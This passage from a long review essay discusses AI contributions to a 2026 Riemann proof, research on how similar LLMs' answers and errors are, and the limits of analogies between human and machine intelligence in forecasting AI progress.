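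Credit for the Riemann proof is also shared. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes a note in which he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. The proof is therefore strong evidence that Claude can find original steps, but weaker evidence that it can choose a promising direction alone.

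Several results from late November could show another kind of originality, the creation of tools that work on many problems. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise matrices. One result establishes a lower limit on the time any method needs to multiply matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the best-known open problem in computer science.

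These results are too recent to judge firmly. The Lean proof of the limit on matrix multiplication covers a narrower statement than the paper does, and no one had announced an independent check of the full proof by 25 November, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight and understanding, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no full paper for people to read, and he doesn't yet fully understand the argument himself. If a creative idea must be useful to others, this is a fair criticism of the result in its present form. But it doesn't show that the system lacks original ideas. An idea in an unreadable manuscript is still new, and mathematicians may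 extract it later, as Bloom did when he reworked one of Astra's disproofs in terms he found more natural.

### Finding the right question

All these systems worked on questions that people had already asked. Adamczewski and Bloom emphasise that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover what the crucial intermediate results should say than to prove them. A long proof requires a system to find such results, so the 2026 record contains some evidence of this ability, but much less evidence that AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

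Kirgis and colleagues tested less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In July, they gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the original papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

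This looks much more like an able but unoriginal researcher, but two cases are very few. Agents that could succeed at 50% of such projects would still fail at two in a row a quarter of the time, and even agents with a 78% success rate would do so about 5% of the time. It would also help to know how other researchers would do with the same question and the same six days.

If the contrast with mathematics is real, one reason may be that mathematicians can check a proof. Suppose a system has a good original idea in one attempt out of 1,000. In 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one, and in mathematics Lean can confirm that a resulting proof is correct. In open-ended research, someone has to recognise the good idea among thousands of others, often before doing the experiment that would test it. Even the expert reviewers in the execution study had trouble with this. A system could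 therefore seem unoriginal outside mathematics even if it has good ideas there just as often.

Another possible reason is that the July agents used older models than those behind the later proofs. Repeating the experiment with the newer models would help separate the two explanations. If the newer models still made no progress on open-ended questions, the difficulty of judging ideas would be the more likely cause. If they succeeded, the July agents probably failed because they were less capable.

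## How much AI systems differ from one another

### Copies of one model

A company may run a million copies of an AI model at once, all with the same parameters. Their outputs differ only because the copies receive different instructions and text, and because a model usually picks each word partly at random. Identical twins also start out alike, but experience changes their brains, whereas using an LLM normally leaves its parameters unchanged.

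Copies of a model can score differently by chance even though they are equally able. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Its copies will average 80, with a standard deviation of 4, so one may score 88 and another 72. But we shouldn't expect the first copy to beat the second on the next test. If we gave all the copies a mathematics test and a law test, the two sets of scores wouldn't correlate, so there would be no positive manifold. A million copies therefore count as one mind when we study how abilities vary between minds.

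Copies of an AI system can come to know different things if they keep notes. After a year, a copy that works for a hospital will have different notes from one that works for a law firm. But if someone gave the hospital copy's notes to the law firm's copy, it could take over the hospital job at once.

Copies of a model also tend to repeat each other's ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

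### Differences that come from the random seed

If Millidge is right that networks have no individual talents, models that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting parameters and the order of their training data, should have the same strengths.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small added component. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

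The researchers then used sentences designed to detect a model that only compares words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the 100 runs into two groups, one that used sentence structure with some success and one that used a method close to matching words.

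Both methods worked about equally well on the standard test, so the random seed could determine which one a run learned. Models with the same training data therefore differed in ability, which counts against the claim that networks have no individual talents. But they differed in a skill that the training examples did not determine, and even the best run was only modestly better than guessing.

Many smaller differences between runs are luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each trained 1,000 times on another language task. For the smaller size, the runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on a second set. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the runs' true ability was 0.21 points. True differences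 therefore made up about 7% of the variance in scores (0.21²/0.80²).

For the larger size, the same calculation gives 86% (2.08²/2.24²). But the paper attributes this to unstable training, in which some runs turn out badly. A run that failed to learn the task is less able than the others, which is different from having a talent of its own.

Those experiments all started from a pretrained model. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues instead compared models trained from scratch, with ten random seeds for each of five model sizes. Accuracy was generally stable across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

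Models agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that choose each of four options equally often would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and on 62.5% with a score of 0.5. They would then give different answers to more than a third of the questions, even if they were equally accurate.

This could mean that the models have different strengths or that they are guessing. The largest had only 410 million parameters, and on four of the eight tests no model did better than chance. To identify a talent for history, for example, researchers would have to show that a run that does unusually well on some history questions also does unusually well on others.

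Today's leading models are far larger, and training one ten times to compare the results would be extremely expensive. Results from the small models suggest that a different random seed would rarely change how well a system does what its developers trained and tested it to do. It might still change what the system does in situations its training didn't cover.

### Models from different companies

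Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models were almost as similar as answers from the same one, even though models from different companies have different parameters and partly different training data. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and used some of the same phrases in advertisements for an imaginary range of iPhone cases.

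These numbers make the ideas look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of their pairs scored above 0.8 for one way of sampling answers. The models do repeat ideas, but less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

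Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of answers from 43 of the original models compared time to a river. They point out that this is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't ask any people. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people or have learned what people usually write.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) used standard creativity tests to compare how much answers vary among LLMs and among people. Different LLMs' answers resembled one another much more than different people's did, even after the researchers controlled for how the answers were structured. This is evidence that a population of LLMs has a narrower range of ideas than a population of people, at least for the models available at the time.

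### When models make the same mistakes

Two able models will usually agree because both are right, so researchers learn more from questions that both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
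| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed with each other more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, design and size.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm used an AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and random rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would put low, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

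Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question differently. Their measure builds on an older one, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined κ by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability that each model gives to every option.

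One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network design, called Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as errors among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of models whose parameters anyone can download. A population that includes both kinds may therefore vary more than one of leading models alone.

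### Similar models or difficult questions?

Models can also make the same mistakes because the questions are hard, even if the models have little in common. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and independently has a 20% chance of getting each of the other questions right. Two such models will each score 60% on average. From those scores, the formula for chance agreement predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on 52% of questions, but the actual figure will average 84%.

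*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed leaderboard data with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and for wrong answers that are especially tempting. Much of the apparent similarity between AI systems disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But this correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models no longer looked related, because a question that all of them got wrong counted as difficult. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They say that these two experiments can't settle which explanation is right. Giving people the same questions would help, since a wrong answer that every AI model but few people give would be a better sign that the models share a weakness.

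Errors in the tests may also partly explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 5% of questions, and good models all give the correct answer to those questions. These questions then account for half the "mistakes" of every model that scores 90%, but at most a tenth of the mistakes of a model that scores 50%. Better models would appear to make similar mistakes even if their real mistakes were unrelated.

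*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from an older study that used different questions. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, forecasters' errors can correlate even when they think independently, because the same outcome is subtracted from each forecast.

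For example, suppose two people forecast the results of coin tosses, scored as 0 or 1. Their forecasts vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each person's errors have a variance of 0.29, of which 0.04 comes from the forecasts and 0.25 from the coin. The two people share only the coin's part, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

Models can share many mistakes and still differ in what they get right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best model scored 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote scored only 84.3%, so it was hard to use the models' combined knowledge without knowing which model to trust.

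### Later training and assigned characters

Developers can train a base model further in many ways. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied whether this further training makes a model's answers repetitive by comparing versions of the same models saved at different stages. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns from example conversations. Subsequent training on preferences and rewards made them only slightly more similar.

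They also trained a base model themselves on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors. None of these concerned the five topics in the test, but the model still developed a favourite comparison for four of them. Adding one example of each favourite made it appear in 48% to 92% of answers. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, though the model could learn an unlikely metaphor after five to seven repetitions. A company that wants its model to produce unusual ideas may therefore have to do more than add a few original examples.

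Later training can change abilities much more than this. For example, GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on rare ones, but this gap mostly disappeared in OpenAI's o1 after training that rewarded reasoning. Two companies could start with the same base model and produce one system that is good at mathematics and another that is good at operating a computer. Epoch AI's comparison of Claude with OpenAI's models is weak evidence that developers' priorities already produce such differences.

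Developers and users can also give a model a character by describing one in the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues told each of 15 models that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and asked for metaphors on 12 topics. This prompt varied the models' language much more clearly than their ideas. By one measure, the number of different directions in which the answers varied rose from 44 to 120. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which would be 3 if the answers were split equally among three ideas, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase wasn't statistically significant.

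That experiment didn't measure ability. An assigned character can't give a model knowledge that is missing from both its parameters and its prompt, but it can affect which abilities the model uses. A model playing a ten-year-old might get wrong a sum it can easily do, and one playing a careful accountant might check its work more often. One model playing a thousand characters could therefore get very different scores on the same test, even though its underlying abilities stay the same.

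### Comparing this variety with people's

There is no common scale for comparing how much AI systems and people vary in general ability. The spread of scores on a leaderboard depends on which models someone chose to include, and adding a hundred small, old models would increase it.

The general factor doesn't provide such a scale either. It accounts for more of the variance among models than among people, but, as with Krakauer's groups of models, its share depends on how widely the members of a group vary in overall level. The share could therefore be larger for models even if their profiles differed exactly as much as people's do.

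Direct comparisons of AI systems and people on the same task are more useful, and their results depend on the task. Wenger and Kenett found much less variety in creative answers among LLMs than among people. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values that leading models and physicians showed in clinical decisions, and found no significant difference in how much those values varied within each group. The amount of variation may still have differed, and the study measured values rather than abilities, but its result is a reason not to assume that AI systems are more alike than people in every respect.

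The number of different models is also a poor measure of how much variety people meet in practice, because a few models may handle most conversations. If three models handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all conversations, two conversations chosen at random will involve the same model 38% of the time. A patient who asks two medical chatbots for an opinion may get the same model twice, which can't happen with two doctors.

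### What could make AI systems more or less alike

Shared training data is an obvious reason for AI systems to be similar. Companies train on much of the same public text, and some of that text now comes from other AI models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the shared text and the AI-generated text may explain why models give such similar answers, but they didn't test this. Some researchers also argue that capable networks converge on similar representations. If they do, training them on different data might not make them very different.

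Companies also have reasons to copy one another. If a rival's new training method works, a company that ignores it will fall behind, and training on a rival's answers can be cheaper than collecting new ones. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, but a match this close suggests a common origin or a problem with the data.

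Specialised products could increase variety. A drug company that trained a model on its own laboratory records might give it abilities that no rival could copy from public text. Customers also have little reason to pay for a second model that does exactly what the first does. But Krakauer's evidence for growing specialisation is weak so far. A specialised model also has to do its job better than the best general model, which may improve at that job too.

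New designs could make AI systems differ more, but differences in design have had modest effects so far. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a basic design raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a company raised it by about 7. Pairs of models with average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. But most of these models were LLMs that learned from similar text, so the results are weak evidence about a system with a very different design that learned mainly from, say, controlling robots.

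General-purpose models built in the current way seem more likely to converge than to diverge, because their developers compete for the same customers with much the same data and methods. This could change if a system kept changing its own parameters as it worked. A single model could then become millions of different minds, as copies that started out identical changed in different ways. After a year, the copy in a hospital and the copy in a law firm might have different skills as well as different notes.

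## When a comparison with human thinking supports a forecast

When an AI system passes a law exam or wins at chess, people tend to expect it to have the other abilities of a person who can do the same. They are arguing by analogy, inferring that two things alike in known respects are also alike in a further one. Such arguments have led to discoveries, but they have also produced some very bad forecasts about AI.

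### How an analogical argument works

In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) uses Reid's argument to explain a method that the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. Hesse listed the features of the two things being compared in separate columns, with matching features side by side. Earth's moon, for example, goes next to the moons of Mars. She then asked how the features within each column are connected. The moons of Mars are a reason to expect life there only if Earth's moon has something to do with life on Earth.

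Many similarities between two things are irrelevant to a forecast, so counting them isn't enough to support it. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often live in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments also live in groups.

Hesse required of an analogy that the shared features be causally connected to the predicted one, and that there be no known difference in anything essential. Bartha considers this too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew that electricity had all thirteen properties, but he knew of no cause that connected the twelve with the thirteenth.

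Bartha thinks earlier accounts relied too heavily on similarities between the two things being compared, a view that *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* also describes. Bartha proposes two conditions instead. First, the shared features must be clearly linked to the predicted one in the familiar case. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

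A difference between two things can even strengthen an analogy between them. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica but a better place for life. Similarly, people make mistakes in long calculations because they get tired, and since computers don't get tired, we have reason to expect them to do better.

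Some analogies show only that an idea is worth testing. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which he had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine would relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this. The curled tails were a good reason to run those tests, but they would not have been enough to establish that the drug relieved pain without them.

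### What an exam pass is evidence of

Someone who passes a bar exam, the test for new lawyers, can usually do related legal work. The exam measures legal knowledge and careful reasoning because candidates differ mainly in these. The exam can leave out most of what the work requires, such as listening to a client, noticing that a document is missing or remembering what a colleague said last week, because nearly all candidates can already do these things.

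Hesse's columns show what an AI system's pass leaves open:

| | Person who passes | AI system that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Answers the questions correctly | Answers the questions correctly |
| Known differences | Has read a limited number of books and remembers past meetings | Has trained on a vast amount of text and may remember nothing from one session to the next |
| Predicted feature | Can do related legal work | Unknown |

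The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, one of which is that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. If an AI system has done so, its score may not predict the same things a person's score would.

Suppose half the human candidates for a job can do it, and 90% of those who can do it pass an exam. If only 20% of the others pass, someone who passes has an 82% chance of being able to do the job (0.45/0.55). Now suppose that half of a group of AI systems can do the job and 90% of those pass, but training on past exams lets 80% of the other systems pass too. Passing the same exam now raises the chance that a system can do the job from 50% to only 53% (0.45/0.85), so a pass is very weak evidence of ability.

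Mitchell gives several examples of how a high score can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming benchmark problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A neural network described in 2018 was good at telling harmless skin lesions from malignant ones, partly because pictures of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but a solver who wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185.

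Mitchell concludes from cases like these that one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI. That is too strong as a claim about which of two models is better, because benchmark scores correlate strongly across models, and a model that beats its rivals on one test will usually beat them on others. But a model can lead its rivals on two tests and still do badly on one of them, so its lead doesn't show that it is good enough to do a job. An exam pass can therefore be good evidence that one AI system is better than another but weak evidence that either could work as a lawyer.

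Mitchell also points out that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Workers have to understand how their tasks affect one another and adapt when something changes. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. The shortage is strong evidence against his advice, but weaker evidence about whether neural networks read scans better than radiologists. Even if a program read every scan better than radiologists did, hospitals might still need them for their other work or because the law requires a doctor's signature.

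### Chess and poetry

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might decline a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Every strong player in history had been a person with many other abilities. People can't calculate very far ahead, so a strong player has to judge at a glance which moves deserve attention, and it was reasonable to think this judgment took general intelligence.

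In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not hold a conversation. Hofstadter was probably right about how people play, but the link failed for computers because they could examine millions of positions a second and so needed far less judgment. Bartha's second condition concerns this sort of critical difference. Computers already calculated much faster than people in 1979, but nobody knew whether speed would be enough.

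The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This broader pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

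The paradox is a good reason not to judge what will be difficult for machines by what is difficult for people. It is less reliable as a rule that the two are opposites. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and neither could resolve the Riemann hypothesis until 2026. Such cases are easy to forget because we don't call them paradoxes.

Moravec's explanation also fits some methods of building AI better than others. If engineers have to write out how a skill works, they will struggle with skills that people perform without knowing how. Developers who train a network on examples don't have to explain the skill. They need enough examples of it, which they had for recognising objects in photographs but not for folding laundry. So Moravec's paradox remained a useful guide to progress in robotics after it had stopped being a good guide to image recognition.

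### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky used a comparison among people to predict how fast AI would improve. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* argued that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, though we tend to imagine them at opposite ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to this argument, all human brains are so alike that only a small improvement separates a dull person from a genius, and an AI that reached the dull person's level would soon pass the genius's.

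One listener objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A commenter called bob unwin9 answered that Einstein and the village idiot share most of their abilities. Both learned a language as children without formal lessons, and both understand what other people want and how ordinary objects behave. This is a fair defence of the picture if the scale covers everything that minds do. On a scale of ability in physics, Einstein would be very far from the village idiot, who would be close to the chimpanzee.

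In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will move quickly through the range of human ability. She imagines a yard of nearly identical rocket cars, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely move because something in them is broken. Fixing a broken one may take an afternoon. But someone who has just built a first car that goes two miles per hour may be two centuries away from a rocket car, because a broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work, unlike the first car. Likewise, the brain of a person with a severe cognitive impairment contains nearly all the design of a genius's brain, but a weak AI doesn't. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living one, yet AI surpassed the abilities of the dead long ago and didn't then move quickly through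 the rest of the range.

Her other argument concerns genetics. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence whether or not it is hard to design a better brain. The differences among people are therefore weak evidence of how hard AI developers will find it to move from one level of intelligence to the next. This removes a reason to expect fast progress without giving a reason to expect slow progress.

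*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, goes further and presents evidence that the human range is wide. In a 1957 study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The group acknowledges that such gaps may come partly from training and personality.

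It also measured how long AI took to cross the human range at particular tasks:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | About 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| Draughts | Beginner to about the best player | About 38 years (1956 to 1994) |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | Over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
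| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Naming what is in a picture (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained | 3 years (2012 to 2015) |

Chess has the best data, because players have numerical ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program from 1957 at about 800, a beginner's rating, and one from 2006 at 2902, slightly above the highest any person had reached by 2020. The gain was about 43 points a year. From 2006 to 2020, the best program gained another 656 points, or about 47 a year. The ratings come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but programs seem to have improved about as fast within the human range as above it.

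The other dates are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) draws mostly on Wikipedia articles that contradict each other in places.

The entries in the table also cover different parts of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers progress only up to high professional level. The programs in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* started close to expert level, so they may have taken ten years to cross a small part of the range.

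AI crossed the human range fastest in the case where skill was defined most narrowly. The beginners in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) were five people who tried the task and named a median of 81% of pictures correctly within five guesses. The expert level was 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. Few people practise naming ImageNet pictures, so nobody knows how well a champion would do. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure more of these crossings, but its aim changed, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

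Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), found the measurements very convincing but still found Yudkowsky's argument persuasive, and looked for ways to reconcile them. One possible explanation is that the measurements mostly concern single games. AI Impacts warns that board games may be unusual, that general intelligence could behave differently, and that progress might not continue at its past pace if AI systems began to improve themselves.

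AI has since advanced far faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In 2023, GPT-4 was still well below an educated adult on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues. Less than four years later, Claude supplied key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a mathematician chose the approach. This progress is still slower than the kind Grace was arguing against, in which AI would never spend years being employable but limited. LLMs have now spent several years in that state.

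Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He noted that this had so far taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. Five years is very short in the history of technology but long enough for a government to pass a law or a student to finish a degree, so whether it counts as fast depends on what someone needs to do in that time.

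Both sides of the dispute also assumed that an AI would be at one point on the scale at any given time. GPT-4o's IQ results didn't fit that assumption, because it outscored nearly everyone in working memory but had not yet fully entered the human range in perceptual reasoning.

### What earlier forecasters got wrong

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked how good several well-known forecasts looked at the time, as well as whether they came true. The earliest came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, including Minsky, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstract concepts.

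Armstrong and his colleagues consider this a reasonable forecast for its time, although it was wildly wrong. The organisers knew more about computers than almost anyone, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so the organisers had no reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence was much harder. They judged difficulty by what people find hard, and Moravec had not yet shown what was wrong with doing so. They also used human words for parts of their models, which made them think they understood more than they did.

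The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the opposite mistake in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). Though he was an outsider to the field, most of his criticism was right. He predicted that the current optimism would fade, and he saw that people rely on context and unconscious perception in ways that existing programs couldn't match. But he went too far when he suggested that digital computers were near their limit and that researchers would eventually have to consider other kinds of machine. By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess and translate most texts well enough to be understood. Dreyfus had shown that computers didn't think as people do, but this didn't settle what they could achieve by other means.

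In his Chinese room argument of 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. The man's answers are perfect, but Searle argued that he understands no Chinese, and that a computer following the same instructions would not either. Searle made clear that the argument puts no limit on what a computer could do. Someone who accepts it can still expect AI to match people on every test, so the argument is not evidence that AI will fail at something.

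Armstrong and his colleagues also checked the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements and judged 42% of them true or weakly true, which is impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. In two reviews of his own predictions, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 and 127 of 147 as correct. His model extended measured trends in computing, which does not require assuming that machines resemble people. The researchers infer that this model deserves more trust than his judgment.

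Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were much worse. In a study of 95 such forecasts, experts disagreed with one another about as widely as non-experts did, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. Over a third of the forecasts put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right, and these experts had to wait decades. Progress that depends on a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is especially hard to date.

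### Seeing too much of ourselves in machines, or too little

It is easy to anthropomorphize an LLM, or read human traits into it, because it calls itself "I" and writes like a person. Mitchell thinks this habit affects research too, because a scientist who pictures an LLM as an individual mind will find it natural to give it an IQ test. Some scholars prefer to compare LLMs with libraries or markets, which also let people use knowledge that others have gathered. An IQ test wouldn't make sense for a library. But that comparison also has limits, because a library can't write a proof that none of its books contain.

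The philosopher Cameron Buckner gave the name anthropofabulation to the opposite mistake, which is judging animals or machines against an idealised picture of human thinking. The kiwi problem could lead to this mistake, because irrelevant numbers sometimes mislead people too. The models' errors show a difference from people only if people do clearly better on the same altered problems. Lewis and Mitchell made that comparison in their analogy experiments and found that people coped with the altered alphabets but the GPT models didn't.

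The same test may put people and machines in different situations. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system can do from what it does on a test. He recommends giving people the machine's constraints, or the machine a person's, before concluding that their abilities differ. For example, an image classifier shown a meaningless pattern has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that the pattern looks a little like a robin. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a classifier had chosen for images made to fool it, the participants guessed right more often than chance.

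Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways to underrate LLMs in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). Researchers may overlook an incidental obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability it has. GPT-5, for example, did much better on the spatial memory task once researchers also described the image in words. Researchers may also dismiss an ability because the model doesn't do the task the way people do, a mistake Dreyfus came close to making.

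A determined defender could blame any failure on an incidental obstacle. A fair test is to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the system then succeeds, as it did in that case. Whether an obstacle is incidental also depends on the forecast. GPT-5's trouble with images is incidental if we want to predict whether it can keep track of where it has searched, but not if we want to predict whether it can search a building using a camera.

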